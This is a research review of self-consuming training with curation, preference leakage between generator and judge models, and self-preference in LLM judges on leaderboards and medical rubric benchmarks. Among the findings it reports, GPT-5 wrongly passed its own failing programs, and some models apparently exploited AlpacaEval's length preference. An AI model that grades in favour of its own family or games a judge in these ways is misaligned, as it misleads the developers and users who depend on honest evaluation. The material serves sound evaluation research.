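A model trained on web data also learns from the outputs of other developers' models. *When and How Human Curation Backfires* (Zhang, Wei and Zhang, 2026) extends the theory to two models that each train on real data and on outputs from both models, some of which people have selected. If each round contains enough real data, both models stabilize. The proof assumes smooth, bowl-shaped training losses, which neural networks do not have, but the experimental results largely matched its predictions.

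More selection by a given preference brings a single model's output closer to that preference, but with two models it can move the output further away. The simplest reason is that some of the selected data comes from the other model and reflects what its users like. But selection can end up moving the output away even when it initially brings it closer.

Zhang and colleagues show how selection can end up lowering the quality it initially raises, using an invented example of a text model and an image model that respond to each other's outputs. Selection directly raises the text model's quality by one unit and lowers a second feature by one unit. Once both models have adjusted to each other, feedback from the change in the second feature subtracts 1.5 units from quality, leaving it half a unit lower overall. With the example's exact numbers, the models would never reach this balance, because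 each update would carry them further from it. Weakening all the feedback equally until they did settle would also remove the reversal. The paper's simulation is better evidence. When its two models were strongly coupled, more selection for one lowered the other's score, even though the initial push was towards a higher score.

In an experiment with two image generators on CIFAR-10, selection favoured warm colours for one and cool colours for the other. Each round used 8,000 images, half real and half selected. The researchers then added 2,000 selected images to the warm model's data, which raised the selected share to 60%. When at most 30% of the warm model's generated data came from the cool model, the added images made its output fit the warm preference better. In a setting where the cool model supplied a larger share, they made the fit worse, because the added images had increasingly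 come from a process that favoured cool colours.

A smaller test used two copies of Qwen2.5-0.5B, one for summarising long articles and one for paraphrasing short texts. Each trained only on the other's data. Their scores on their own tasks hardly changed, but their scores on the other's kind of text improved. Testing a model only on its main task can therefore miss changes that selection causes elsewhere.

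### Preferences that shift with exposure

The original theory keeps the selector's preference fixed, but people may come to like what they see often. In *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences*, Wei, Xie and colleagues (2026) let the preference move slightly towards the model's average output after each round. With a fixed preference for style A, style A wins from any starting share above zero, but if the preference can move, either style may win, depending on which has the early advantage.

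Without reference data, each possible output has an end state in which that output is all the model produces and all people want. The proof that an early advantage leads to such a state covers only cases where people already prefer the output and where, under the paper's conditions, it makes up at least three quarters of what the model produces.

In the experiments, a much smaller starting share was enough. Aeroplanes began at about 10% of the generated images, and with an initial preference for aeroplanes they passed 95% within 20 rounds. An initial preference for cats led to cats instead. However, these runs provide little evidence about exposure, because the preference moved by only 1% of the distance each round and a fixed preference for aeroplanes would also have led to aeroplanes, as it did for Ferbach and colleagues.

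The theory predicts that, with enough reference data, training reaches the same end state from any starting point. In the experiments, both runs stayed close to equal class shares when 90% of each round's data was real. For choices as sharp as those in the experiments, the theorem's condition would allow only about one synthetic example in ten billion. Even if people chose almost at random, it would require more than five sixths of the data to be real. The experiments are therefore better evidence than the theorem that a practical amount of reference data works.

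The choice of reference data matters as well as the amount. Wei and colleagues wanted each of four classes to keep at least 8% of the output, despite an initial preference for aeroplanes. When half the data was real and spread evenly across classes, the four ended at 5.9% to 7.7%. Raising the real share to 80% kept them all above 8%. A reference set designed to contain more of these four classes also kept them above 8%, with only a third of the data real and at two thirds of the cost under the prices the researchers assumed.

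### Where real development differs

Developers do not keep one judge for ten generations. If each generation's judge had an equally strong preference but in a random direction, the shifts would partly cancel. In the many-candidate version of the two-style example, ten rounds would typically take one style from 50% to about 70%, instead of 94%. The shifts may cancel less if the judges come from the same model family, because those judges are more likely to prefer the same style.

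Several selectors can also act within one round. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data* (Wei and Zhang, 2025) found that, with two selectors, the average reward under one's preference keeps rising if the other tends to favour the same outputs. If their preferences conflict, the reward may rise and fall without settling, and adding real data does not guarantee a steady rise.

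*The Alignment Game* (Falahati, Mohammadi Amiri and colleagues, 2025) studies a developer who filters a model's outputs and a public that decides which of them to share and keep. It proves that repeated selection of this kind cannot simultaneously preserve variety, give both sides equal influence and reach a result that does not depend on the starting point.

Developers also add new human data between generations, while the theory uses a fixed reference set. New data is a better safeguard if it is independent of the model, but web text is becoming less independent. In the two-style example, suppose the previous model wrote 24% of the reference half, which is about the share of recent web pages that contain machine text. Style A would then settle at 54% instead of 53%. At this level, contamination weakens the safeguard only slightly, but the effect would grow with the share of machine text.

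Finally, developers can notice a habit and remove it. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes a loop that ran across several versions of GPT-5. After the launch of GPT-5.1, ChatGPT's use of the word "goblin" rose by 175%. OpenAI traced the habit to a reward meant to encourage a "Nerdy" personality that users could select. In 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI checked, the reward tended to score answers higher if they mentioned goblins or gremlins. OpenAI does not say whether a language model produced the scores.

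The personality accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of goblins. Mentions also grew by nearly the same proportion during training in answers without the personality. OpenAI thinks that reusing the model's answers as fine-tuning data contributed to this spread, and it found many mentions of goblins and gremlins in the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5. It did not measure how much of the increase came from that reuse and how much came from the reward's effect spreading within a single training run.

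OpenAI withdrew the personality in March 2026, removed the reward and filtered the creature words out of its training data. GPT-5.5 had begun training before the company found the cause, and it mentioned goblins more often than its predecessor. OpenAI had to add an instruction against them to its coding tool, Codex. The habit lasted for several versions even though it was conspicuous, and OpenAI found it because people complained about odd words, not because test scores dropped. Users would be much less likely to complain about a subtler habit, such as a slight preference for tidy explanations.

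## Judges scoring models trained on a relative's data

A model's subtle habit could get through testing if the model grading the tests tends to score it highly. This is most likely when the judge is closely related to the model that wrote the training data, because the student model trained on that data has learned a style the judge may already favour. *Preference Leakage* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2025) named this effect. It differs from data leakage, in which a model has seen the test questions during training, because here the student has never seen them.

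Preference leakage occurs when a related judge gives a student higher scores on average than an unrelated judge of equal ability would.

### Three generators, three judges

GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B each answered the same 30,000 prompts from UltraFeedback, a public collection. Li and colleagues then fine-tuned two student models, Mistral 7B and Qwen2.5 14B, separately on each set of answers. They used the pretrained versions of the students because the chat versions might already have learned from another model's output. The three models that wrote the training data then judged the students' answers to the 500 difficult questions in Arena-Hard and the 805 questions in AlpacaEval 2.0. Each comparison was between two copies of the same base model that differed only in whose answers they were trained on, so no judge saw its own text.

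The leakage score compares the two judges whose students are competing. Let a be the share of wins that judge i gives its own student, and m the average of what judges i and j give that same student. Let b and n be the corresponding figures for judge j and its student. Then

score = ½ × [(a − m) / m + (b − n) / n].

If judge i gives its student 60% of the wins and judge j gives that student 40%, the average is 50% and the first term is (60 − 50)/50, or 20%. The second term is also 20%, so the score is 20%, matching the 20-point gap between the judges. For the Mistral students on AlpacaEval, GPT-4o gave its own student 55.1% of the wins and Gemini gave that student 36.8%, a gap of 18.3 points and a score of 18.4%.

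The score and the gap drift apart when one student is much better than the other. Without ties, the formula reduces to

score = gap / (4 × m × (1 − m)),

so a 20-point gap between 90% and 70% gives a score of 31%.

Because only the judge changes, a student's real quality largely cancels out, as it does in the corrected test by Awuni and colleagues. But the gap is the sum of both judges' biases. If two students are equally good and each judge favours its own by 10 points, the gap is 20 points. It is also 20 points if one judge favours its student by 20 and the other is impartial. A score of 23.6% therefore means an average bias of about 12 points per judge.

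### Which judges disagree about their students

The main experiment covered the first three pairs in the table, and Li and colleagues later added Claude 3.5 Sonnet. All figures are leakage scores in percent.

| Generators and judges | Mistral, Arena-Hard | Mistral, AlpacaEval | Mistral, average | Qwen, Arena-Hard | Qwen, AlpacaEval | Qwen, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 | 28.7 | 18.4 | 23.6 | 37.1 | 18.6 | 27.9 |
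| GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 | −1.5 | 1.4 | −0.1 | 1.0 | 2.3 | 1.7 |
| Llama 3.3 and Gemini 1.5 | 13.1 | 19.8 | 16.4 | 25.4 | 18.4 | 21.9 |
| GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 | 12.2 | 8.6 | 10.4 | 13.0 | 10.4 | 11.7 |
| Gemini 1.5 and Claude 3.5 | 16.5 | 7.1 | 11.8 | 18.5 | 11.1 | 14.8 |
| Llama 3.3 and Claude 3.5 | −4.4 | −2.6 | −3.5 | 0.0 | 1.7 | 0.9 |

Every pair that includes Gemini has a clearly positive score. The only other pair that does is GPT-4o with Claude. If each score is the sum of two judges' biases, the best fit to the six averages gives Gemini a bias of 16 with the Mistral students and 19 with the Qwen students, GPT-4o about 7 with both, and Claude and Llama between −3 and 1. This rough calculation misses individual scores by up to 5 points, but the estimates are similar for both sets of students. Preference leakage looks more like a strong tendency in Gemini and a moderate one in GPT-4o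 than a general property of judges.

A small human evaluation gave similar results. Three annotators compared the students' answers to 100 AlpacaEval questions, with each comparison decided by majority vote. Relative to these human choices, Gemini favoured its own students most, followed by GPT-4o and then Llama. Li and colleagues suggest that a generator with a distinctive style gives its students more to copy.

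The main score uses no human standard. A high score shows that two judges disagree about the same pair of students, and Gemini could in principle be the correct one. A score near zero is also ambiguous. GPT-4o and Llama may agree about their students because they share preferences, and any shared preference would cancel out of the score, as a shared preference for machine text does when both answers come from machines.

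Li and colleagues did use human labels in a later test, built from existing comparisons, with GPT-4 as the judge. GPT-4 scored 17.8 points on a measure algebraically the same as the one Wataoka and colleagues applied to Chatbot Arena. It's unclear what this figure measures, because Li and colleagues describe the pairs in two ways. In their main text, one answer in each pair came from a student of GPT-4, such as Vicuna or Alpaca. In their appendix, GPT-4's own answer was compared with a student's, in which case the bias would be ordinary self-preference. The test mainly compared remedies for the bias, and a form of calibration did best.

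Repeating the main experiment three times with the Mistral students hardly changed the scores. Rewording the judges' instructions changed them more. For the GPT-4o and Gemini pair, the Arena-Hard score rose from 28.7% to 38.7%, while the AlpacaEval score fell from 18.4% to 16.5%. In a significance test on Arena-Hard, all the original pairs that included Gemini scored reliably above zero, but GPT-4o with Llama did not. The score for Llama and Gemini with the Mistral students is 7.4% in that test but 13.1% in the main results, and the paper does not explain the difference. The effect also appeared in Chinese, where the average score for a Qwen3 8B student was 32.1%, compared with 25.7% in English.

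Across thirteen students from three model lines, smaller ones tended to have higher scores. The smallest Llama 3 student, with one billion parameters, averaged 26.8%, and the one with eight billion averaged 23.4%. Li and colleagues think small models mostly pick up features that recur constantly in the training answers, such as formatting. The trend is uneven, and no student scored below 23%, so using a larger student gives little protection at these sizes.

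### Relatives at one remove

Developers often use one model to write training data and another to judge the result, so Li and colleagues varied how the two models were related. They did this only for the Mistral students with GPT-4o and Gemini, a pair with one of the strongest effects.

| Relation between generator and judge | Arena-Hard (%) | AlpacaEval (%) | Average (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| same model | 28.7 | 18.4 | 23.6 |
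| generator trained on the judge's answers, same prompts | 17.8 | 20.7 | 19.3 |
| generator trained on the judge's answers, new prompts | 18.3 | 26.3 | 22.3 |
| same family, same series | 10.1 | 7.6 | 8.9 |
| same family, different series | 3.3 | 2.2 | 2.8 |

In the family tests, GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Flash still wrote the training data. GPT-4 Turbo and Gemini 1.5 Pro judged in the "same series" condition, and GPT-3.5 Turbo and Gemini 1.0 Pro judged in the other condition. Halving 8.9 gives about 4.5 points per judge, close to the bonus of about 5 points implied by the four-family panel. The agreement may be a coincidence, since the two experiments share no models, but it suggests that a student picks up enough of its generator's style to affect the scores given by the generator's relatives.

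The drop to 2.8% may reflect distance within the family, poor judging, or both. GPT-3.5 Turbo and Gemini 1.0 Pro are older and much weaker judges. A judge that picks at random when it cannot tell which answer is better moves both students' win rates towards 50%, which shrinks the gap whatever the judge's preferences. If both judges picked at random in half the comparisons, the gap would be half as large.

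The inheritance rows cover a second generation of students. The Mistral students that had learned from GPT-4o or Gemini wrote their own answers, and a fresh copy of Mistral trained on those. GPT-4o and Gemini then judged the new students, which had not trained on any text written by either judge. The average score was 19.3% when the first students answered the prompts they had trained on and 22.3% when they answered new ones, at least four fifths of the original 23.6%. Memorised answers can't explain this, because the score was no lower with new prompts.

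The averages combine opposite changes in the score, which fell by about a third on Arena-Hard but rose on AlpacaEval. The rise is probably noise, because a copy of a copy has no obvious reason to resemble the original more closely than the first copy does. The true loss per generation could range from very little to a third.

A writing style that GPT-4o and Gemini reward survived the second round. The Mistral models did no judging, so the experiment does not show that they also acquired the judges' preference for that style. Like Alder 2 in the earlier example, they may have learned to write in a style without learning to reward it. Both rounds also consisted purely of imitation, with no human data and no selection for or against the style.

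*Assistant-Guided Mitigation of Teacher Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, by Liu, Li and colleagues, describes small judges that learn from a stronger model's verdicts and come to favour that model's answers. Those judges trained on verdicts, whereas *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* (2026) tested whether students pick up a teacher's opinions from ordinary task data. Teachers that leaned towards the views of different demographic groups labelled data for unrelated tasks, and three small students trained on the labels. In every combination of teacher, task and student, the students' opinions differed in the same direction as their teachers' did, though least in Qwen3 1.7B. A student can therefore pick up opinions as well as style from its generator, but this doesn't show that it would judge answers by those opinions.

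### Writing the data or only labelling it

Li and colleagues also tested whether labelling answers affects a student as much as writing them, again with Mistral, GPT-4o and Gemini. They first fine-tuned Mistral, the student, on human-written answers, then had it write two answers to each prompt. GPT-4o or Gemini marked the better answer, and the researchers used DPO to train Mistral on those labels. In a third condition, the student received no training from either model and only saw four of the generator's answers as examples in its prompt.

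| How the generator influenced the student | Arena-Hard (%) | AlpacaEval (%) | Average (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| student imitated its answers | 28.7 | 18.4 | 23.6 |
| student trained by DPO on its labels | 7.7 | 2.7 | 5.2 |
| its answers served as examples in the prompt | −4.2 | −1.1 | −2.7 |

Writing the data had more than four times the effect of labelling it. Li and colleagues relate this to earlier findings that models memorise less in preference training than in direct imitation. A simpler reason to expect the gap is that the two students' training data differed less under DPO. Under imitation, they trained on 30,000 pairs of different texts, while under DPO their data differed only where GPT-4o and Gemini disagreed about which answer was better. If the judges agreed on, say, 80% of the pairs, that share of the training signal was identical for both students.

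The 5.2% figure is the study's most direct evidence on selection, but it is weak. It comes from one pair of judges and one round of training, it was not separately tested for significance, and the student model started from a different point than in the imitation condition. Rewording the judges' prompt shifted some scores by more than 5.2%. No effect here is close to the one in the theoretical example, where DPO turned a 55-to-45 preference into an 88% preference.

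Developers also mix one model's answers with data from elsewhere. Li and colleagues tested this by making GPT-4o's or Gemini's answers 10%, 30%, 50% or 70% of the training set and filling the rest with human-written text or answers from various other models. The leakage score rose roughly in line with the share of GPT-4o or Gemini answers, and they found no threshold below which the effect vanished.

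### Style without recognition

Panickssery and colleagues proposed that judges favour their own text because they recognise it. Li and colleagues tested whether the three judges could recognise their students' answers. The judges were right 41.0% to 53.2% of the time when shown one answer and asked whether one of their students had written it. When they were shown two answers and asked which was their student's, GPT-4o was right 52.0% of the time, Gemini 44.2% and Llama 29.8%.

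Li and colleagues describe these results as close to guessing, which fits all but the last. Guessing between two answers would be right half the time, but the last model was wrong in 70% of cases, so it may well have detected a difference and attributed it to the wrong student.

BERT, a small language model from 2018 that researchers often use for classification, was trained on 80% of the three students' answers. It then matched 82.4% of the rest to the right student, where guessing would give 33%. The students' texts therefore carry a mark of the model they learned from. In controlled tests, *Reference-Based Distillation Detection in LLMs* (2026) found such a mark after the student had trained on only 32 examples, when the true teacher already ranked first among the candidates.

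The comparison between BERT and the judges is uneven because BERT learned from labelled examples, while the judges had to guess how "your student" might write. The judges' failure to recognise their students is consistent with the familiarity explanation, which does not require recognition, but Li and colleagues did not measure how predictable the students' text was to the judges.

To try to remove the mark left by the students' training data, Qwen3 8B rewrote their answers to neutralise the style, formatting or wording while keeping the content, and the judges compared the rewritten versions. For GPT-4o and Gemini, the score fell from 17.5% to 9.0% after neutralising style, 9.8% after neutralising formatting and 11.2% after neutralising wording. For Llama and Gemini, it fell from 18.8% to 14.6%, 14.5% and 18.2% respectively.

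Li and colleagues conclude that style and formatting matter most and wording little. The second pair supports this better than the first, where changing the wording still cut the score by more than a third. The same third model rewrote both students' answers in every condition, which would make them more alike regardless of the instruction. A neutral rewrite, with no instruction to remove a feature, would have shown how much of the drop comes from rewriting alone. For the two Gemini pairs, a good part of the score remained in every condition, so either the rewriting was incomplete or the judges were also responding to content.

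Google had withdrawn Gemini 1.5 by the time of this experiment, so Gemini 2.0 judged instead. The baseline scores of 17.5% and 18.8% are still close to those Gemini 1.5 produced on AlpacaEval. This is hard to reconcile with the 2.8% for judges from a different series, and is another reason to suspect that the older judges scored low partly because they judged badly.

The effect was smallest on mathematics and larger on programming and writing. Leakage was also smaller when judges cited completeness as a reason than when they cited fairness. The paper's summary of this passage states that objective questions are more affected, which is evidently an error. GPT-4o, one of the judges being tested, sorted both the questions and the reasons into categories.

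### From the laboratory to leaderboards

To see whether leakage affects public rankings, Li and colleagues compared the rankings of 41 models on AlpacaEval 2.0, where a preview version of GPT-4 is the judge, with their rankings on LMArena (formerly Chatbot Arena), where people vote. The three sizes of Vicuna, which were trained on conversations with ChatGPT, ranked an average of 1.33 places higher with the GPT-4 judge than with human voters. GPT-4 Preview itself ranked one place higher. Li and colleagues take this to mean that leakage can distort a leaderboard more than self-preference does.

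The numbers are too small to support that conclusion. An average of 1.33 over three models is a total of four places, and the comparison with self-preference uses only one model, which moved by one place. Models shift by a place or two between any two rankings, and the paper doesn't report how far unrelated models moved. The same list includes a Mistral model trained on OpenHermes 2.5, the collection written mostly by GPT-4, which would have been a natural fourth case.

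Newer models have been tested only indirectly. In *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth*, DeShong, Kannan and colleagues (2026) trained two small models to coach dental hygiene students, using up to 3,800 examples written by Claude Sonnet 5. Claude Sonnet 5.5 was one of the five judges. If it favoured models trained on Claude's text, its scores for both models should have risen relative to GPT-6.1 Sol's as they trained on more of that text. Seven measures for each model gave 14 changes, of which three went clearly in the predicted direction and six went clearly the other way. No measure showed the predicted change in both models.

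This null result comes from a design that would struggle to detect the effect. The smallest training set already had 1,000 examples, and if 32 are enough to have a detectable effect on style, students trained on that set may already have learned most of Claude's style. No student was trained on another model's data, so the students trained on Claude's data had no comparison group. For two of the seven measures, every judge also graded the answers against a reference that Claude had written. Experts had not graded the answers, so the standard was GPT-6.1 Sol, which was an outlier on several measures.

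*CSWBench* (2026), a test of creative writing that mixes languages, compares judges with humans by subtracting the consensus of three human raters from each judge's score. On the shorter of its two kinds of story, a GPT judge favoured GPT models. Excluding that judge's scores for GPT models did not change the models' ranking. The judge scored writing by GPT models themselves, not by student models trained on it, so the result is more relevant to family preference than to leakage.

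*Mitigating Preference Leakage via Strict Estimator Separation for Normative Generative Ranking* (2026) studied labels rather than written answers. It used one judge to label training data for a search system and a different judge to grade the results. A large ranking model trained directly on the labels scored 0.577 on a common measure of ranking quality, while a smaller model trained on the large model's output scored 0.771. The proposed explanation is that the large model learned the first judge's quirks, which didn't raise its score with the second judge, and the smaller model had too little capacity to copy them. If so, a judge's quirks can pass into a model through labels and then be lost in the next round of training, unlike the style in the Mistral experiment. The study did not isolate the quirks, so this explanation is still a hypothesis.

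Some benchmarks now try to exclude related judges. *CoEval* (2026), a method for ranking models on custom tasks, cites preference leakage and drops any judge that comes from the same company as the model it is scoring. The correction made no difference to its results. But leakage comes from a model's training data, which another company's model may have written. In the experiment by Li and colleagues, GPT-4o and Gemini judges favored Mistral and Qwen models trained on the judges' own outputs, and a same-company rule would have excluded none of those judges. To exclude judges based on training data, a benchmark would need to know which models wrote that data, and most developers do not publish this.

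## Industry evaluations in which a model family grades itself

An automatic leaderboard usually uses one model to judge all its entries, and that judge may belong to the same family as some of them. The judge's preferences then affect every model's rank, so developers who want a higher rank have a reason to train their models to match those preferences. OpenAI's models have often been the judge, on general leaderboards in 2024 and more recently on medical benchmarks that OpenAI built.

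### How one judge's choices become a ranking

AlpacaEval began as a development tool for Alpaca, an early chat model, and grew into a public leaderboard of more than 120 models. Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, describe how it works. The model under test and a baseline model, GPT-4 Turbo, answer the same 805 instructions. A judge that also runs on GPT-4 Turbo reads each pair of answers in random order and gives a probability that the tested model's answer is the better one. The leaderboard sorts models by

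win rate = 100 × average probability that the judge prefers the model's answer to the baseline's.

A model scores 50% if the judge favors its answers and the baseline's equally. The listed models are never compared with each other directly, so their order depends entirely on how GPT-4 Turbo rates each model's answers against its own.

Arena-Hard-Auto is similar but uses harder questions. In *From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks*, Li, Chiang and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4 Turbo score 200,000 user prompts from Chatbot Arena for seven qualities, such as specificity and complexity, and then drew 500 prompts from the topics that scored well. For each prompt, the judge writes its own solution, then compares the tested model's answer with one from an older version of GPT-4 on a five-point scale. It then repeats the comparison with the answers swapped. A Bradley–Terry model, a standard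 method for estimating strength from wins and losses, turns the 1,000 judgments into a win rate. Testing one model cost about $20.

The paper mentions Gemini 1.5 Pro as a possible judge, but its main comparison with other benchmarks used GPT-4 Turbo. In that version, GPT-4 models selected the questions, wrote the baseline answers and graded the results. Having the judge solve the problem first probably helps it with difficult questions. It also lets the judge compare the two answers with its own, which could favour whichever is more similar to it.

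Using GPT-4 as the baseline also changes which scores a family bonus would distort. When a GPT model is compared with the baseline, the judge is related to both, so the bonus roughly cancels. A model from another family is always compared with a baseline that the judge favours. With the odds ratio of 1.31 from the four-family panel, used here only for scale, an outside model as good as the baseline would win 1/(1 + 1.31), or 43%, of its comparisons instead of 50%. The GPT models' scores would be about right and the other models' scores would be up to 7 points too low, which produces the same ranking as a bonus for the GPT models.

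### Bias and the gaps between neighbours

Awuni and colleagues compared their average family lift of 6.7 points with the gaps between the top ten models on AlpacaEval 2.0 as of 7 May 2026. The median gap between adjacent models was 1.09 points, and eight of the nine gaps were smaller than 6.7. They call this only a comparison of scale, because the lift and the win rate are different quantities and their panel contained no GPT judge.

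Arena-Hard's entries were just as close together. In the scores listed on Stanford AIMS Lab's *Arena-Hard-Auto* page, the median gap in the top ten is 0.7 points out of 100, and the models in third through tenth place are within 5 points of each other. Four of the ten are OpenAI models. If the judge had given each of them 5 extra points, removing those points would leave o1-mini and o1-preview in first and second place, because o1-preview leads the next model by 5.9 points. GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o, in seventh and eighth, would fall behind Qwen2.5 72B and an early version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The scores don't show whether the judge gave such a bonus.

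If a judge scores its own model family too highly, the order of the other models does not change. For example, any bias GPT-4 Turbo had toward GPT-4o would not affect how Claude and Qwen rank against each other, unless one of them had been trained on GPT-4's answers and so benefited from preference leakage. Family bias would therefore affect a limited set of comparisons, though these include the ones between the judge's developer and its competitors.

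The error bars on a leaderboard don't account for a judge's preference for its own model family. Li, Chiang and colleagues calculate theirs by repeatedly resampling the judge's verdicts. Among 20 leading models, 87.4% of pairs had intervals that did not overlap, compared with 22.6% on MT-Bench. This shows that the judge separates models consistently, but a constant preference for one family would appear in every resample, so it would shift the scores without widening the intervals.

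Agreement with human votes is a better check, since the voters belong to no model family, but it is a coarse one. AlpacaEval's corrected ranking has a Spearman correlation of 0.98 with Chatbot Arena's across 38 models. Spearman's formula is

correlation = 1 − 6 × (sum of squared differences in rank) / (n × (n² − 1)),

so with n = 38, the squared differences add up to about 183, and a typical model sits about two places away from where human voters put it. Arena-Hard's 0.932 across 20 models implies about the same displacement. A bias that moved one family's few entries up by two places each would fit comfortably within either figure.

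Length was a much larger problem on AlpacaEval than any family effect measured so far. GPT-4 Turbo's win rate against its own ordinary answers was 22.9% when Dubois and colleagues told it to be concise and 64.3% when they asked for as much detail as possible. They fitted a regression in which the log-odds of a win depend on the model, the difference in length and the difficulty of the instruction, and recalculated every win rate with the length difference set to zero. This narrowed GPT-4 Turbo's range to between 41.9% and 51.6% and raised AlpacaEval's correlation with human votes from 0.94 to 0.98.

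The correction changed the ranking considerably. A version of GPT-4 that wrote short answers rose 20 places, while open models trained with reinforcement learning dropped the most. Dubois and colleagues consider this consistent with those models having exploited the judge's preference for length. If they are right, GPT-4 Turbo's preference influenced models from many other developers through the leaderboard rather than through training on its text. AlpacaEval's designers had originally left length uncorrected because people also like longer answers, but models could exploit the judge's preference in ways that probably would not have worked on people.

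The same regression could not remove a bonus that the judge gives to its own model family. It can separate the effect of length from the effect of the model because one model's answers vary in length. But the relationship between the judge and the model is the same for all 805 instructions, so any such bonus becomes part of the estimate of the model's strength, as in Awuni and colleagues' uncorrected measure.

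Both leaderboards' judges are long out of date, and the leaderboards' results are now mainly of historical interest. Newer benchmarks often use rubrics instead, which make scores depend less on the judge's preferences.

### Yes-or-no criteria

OpenAI's HealthBench tests answers to health questions. It has 5,000 conversations and 48,562 physician-written criteria, with a median of 11 per conversation. A criterion might be that the answer tells the user to go to hospital. The grader decides only whether the answer meets each criterion and doesn't see how many points it is worth. Some criteria describe faults, and an answer that meets one loses points. *ClinConsensus* (2026), a benchmark of Chinese medical models, lists GPT-4.1 as HealthBench's only grader and notes that OpenAI checked the grader against physicians' judgments. ClinConsensus pairs a GPT-5.1 grader with a small Qwen judge trained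 under physicians' supervision.

*Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* tested whether narrow questions of this kind remove self-preference. Twelve models from five families answered the same prompts and graded each other's answers and their own. The researchers looked only at criteria that an answer fails and counted how often a judge wrongly passed it. Their measure is

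ratio = rate of wrong passes for the judge's own answers / average rate for unrelated models' answers.

A ratio of 1 means that the judge is as lenient with other families as with itself.

A program can determine the correct verdict on two of the benchmarks. IFEval has 541 prompts with instructions such as avoiding commas. The LiveCodeBench subset has 177 programming problems with 5,685 tests, and the judge had to decide whether a program would pass each test. HealthBench has no such check, so the standard was a majority vote of five judges, one from each model family.

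The table shows seven of the twelve judges. The percentages are rates of wrong passes. The last column shows the difference between the HealthBench score each judge gave itself and the majority's score for it, minus that judge's average difference from the majority across all twelve models.

| Judge | LiveCodeBench, own (%) | LiveCodeBench, unrelated (%) | HealthBench, own (%) | HealthBench, unrelated (%) | Shift in own HealthBench score (points) |
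|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 38.0 | 1.9 | 8.3 | 5.4 | +4.63 |
| GPT-oss-120B | 19.9 | 3.3 | 8.4 | 8.4 | −1.05 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 29.7 | 16.6 | 3.1 | 3.3 | +1.52 |
| Qwen3 235B | 6.3 | 7.6 | 10.2 | 9.1 | +0.22 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 77.8 | 57.9 | 17.0 | 24.1 | −0.19 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 52.3 | 50.9 | 38.0 | 34.5 | −1.08 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 13.9 | 9.0 | 56.1 | 48.4 | +10.90 |

GPT-5 was 20 times as likely to wrongly pass its own failing programs as those of unrelated models. The effect on a leaderboard would be smaller than this ratio suggests, because GPT-5's programs failed only 337 of the 5,685 tests. It wrongly passed 128 of those failures, which would add 2.3 points to its score, compared with 0.1 at the rate it applied to unrelated models. So its bonus on this benchmark is about 2 points, leaving aside any tests it wrongly marked as failed. On HealthBench the ratio is only 1.5,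 but GPT-5's score rises by 4.6 points because its answers fall short of far more criteria there.

It's hard to tell how much of the programming result is favouritism, since a model may misread a problem both when solving it and when grading the solution. To control for difficulty, the researchers compared GPT-5 with each of three other strong models on tests that both had failed, and GPT-5 still passed its own programs 5 to 12 times as often as the other model's. This doesn't control for how visible the mistakes are, since one program may crash where another returns a plausible wrong number. A comparison with programs that return the same wrong output as GPT-5's would come closer to settling the question. The cause matters less for a leaderboard, because the score is too high in both cases.

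The family pattern on LiveCodeBench is nearly as strong. GPT-5 was 12 times as likely to pass a failing program by GPT-oss-120B, an open model from the same developer, as one by an unrelated model. GPT-oss-120B favoured GPT-5's programs (a ratio of 9.0) more than its own (6.0). Shared training may cause the two models to miss the same errors.

On IFEval, eleven of the twelve ratios were above 1, but only two were clearly above it. A bigger weakness was that most judges missed failures regardless of which model wrote the text. Gemma 3 27B's verdicts were right 89% of the time, yet it passed 94 of its own 99 failures and 88% of unrelated models' failures. Most answers meet most criteria, so a judge can pass nearly everything and still have high accuracy.

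On HealthBench, seven judges raised their own scores and five lowered them, which is less uniform than the clear pattern of self-preference the paper describes. The average shift was +1.4 points, or +0.5 without Gemma 3 4B, the least accurate judge. GPT-5's bonus is more robust than the average. Its ratio of 1.54 fell to 1.38 when the researchers compared it only with models of similar quality, and rose to 1.67 when they excluded its own family from the majority vote. The standard is still a vote of language models, which may have similar preferences.

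Self-preference varied by topic. In conversations about communication, the odds of a wrong pass rose 6.5 times as much for a judge's own answers, though the 95% interval is wide, from 1.1 to 38. For emergency referrals and global health, the factor was about 2. The researchers connect these differences to how subjective the topics are. However, the criteria that HealthBench labels as assessing communication quality, which ought to be among the most subjective, showed no extra self-preference.

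The study also offers evidence on the dispute over whether self-preference comes from recognition or familiarity. Nine open models labelled each output as their own or not. On LiveCodeBench, the ratio was 1.88 for their own programs that they recognised and 0.72 for those they didn't. It was still 1.48 among the most predictable programs, so familiarity did not explain the whole effect. Recognition may not be the cause either, because judging a program correct may make a model more likely to label it as its own.

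Yes-or-no criteria reduce self-preference but do not remove it. On IFEval, the bias was significantly weaker when judges used rubrics than when they chose the better of two answers, but about the same as when they gave each answer a single score.

Some leaderboards now use language models to judge factual questions. The *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026) of Arena, formerly Chatbot Arena, describes one such change. One of Arena's measures counts how often an AI agent's commands fail through the agent's own mistake. Simple rules used to identify these failures, but they wrongly flagged correct tests and empty searches and missed some errors that other commands had hidden. In October 2026, Arena replaced the rules with a language model, which will probably make fewer mistakes. But the rules made the same mistakes for every model family, and the LiveCodeBench results are a reason to check whether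 the new judge does too.

### Eight models ranking medical answers

All the judges in the rubric study date from 2025 or earlier. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues, 2026) tested eight newer ones, two each from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Qwen. The models answered 620 questions that practising physicians had submitted to OpenEvidence, a medical search platform. Each model then judged all eight anonymised answers to every question, presented in random order. It scored them from 0 to 5 on accuracy, usefulness, sources, verifiability and completeness, and ranked them from best to worst.

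The main measure takes one answer and compares the places that different judges give it:

rank bias = average place from the other seven judges − place from the model that wrote it.

If the other judges rank an answer fourth on average and the model that wrote it ranks it second, the bias is +2. The answer's real quality cancels out, as it does in the corrected test by Awuni and colleagues.

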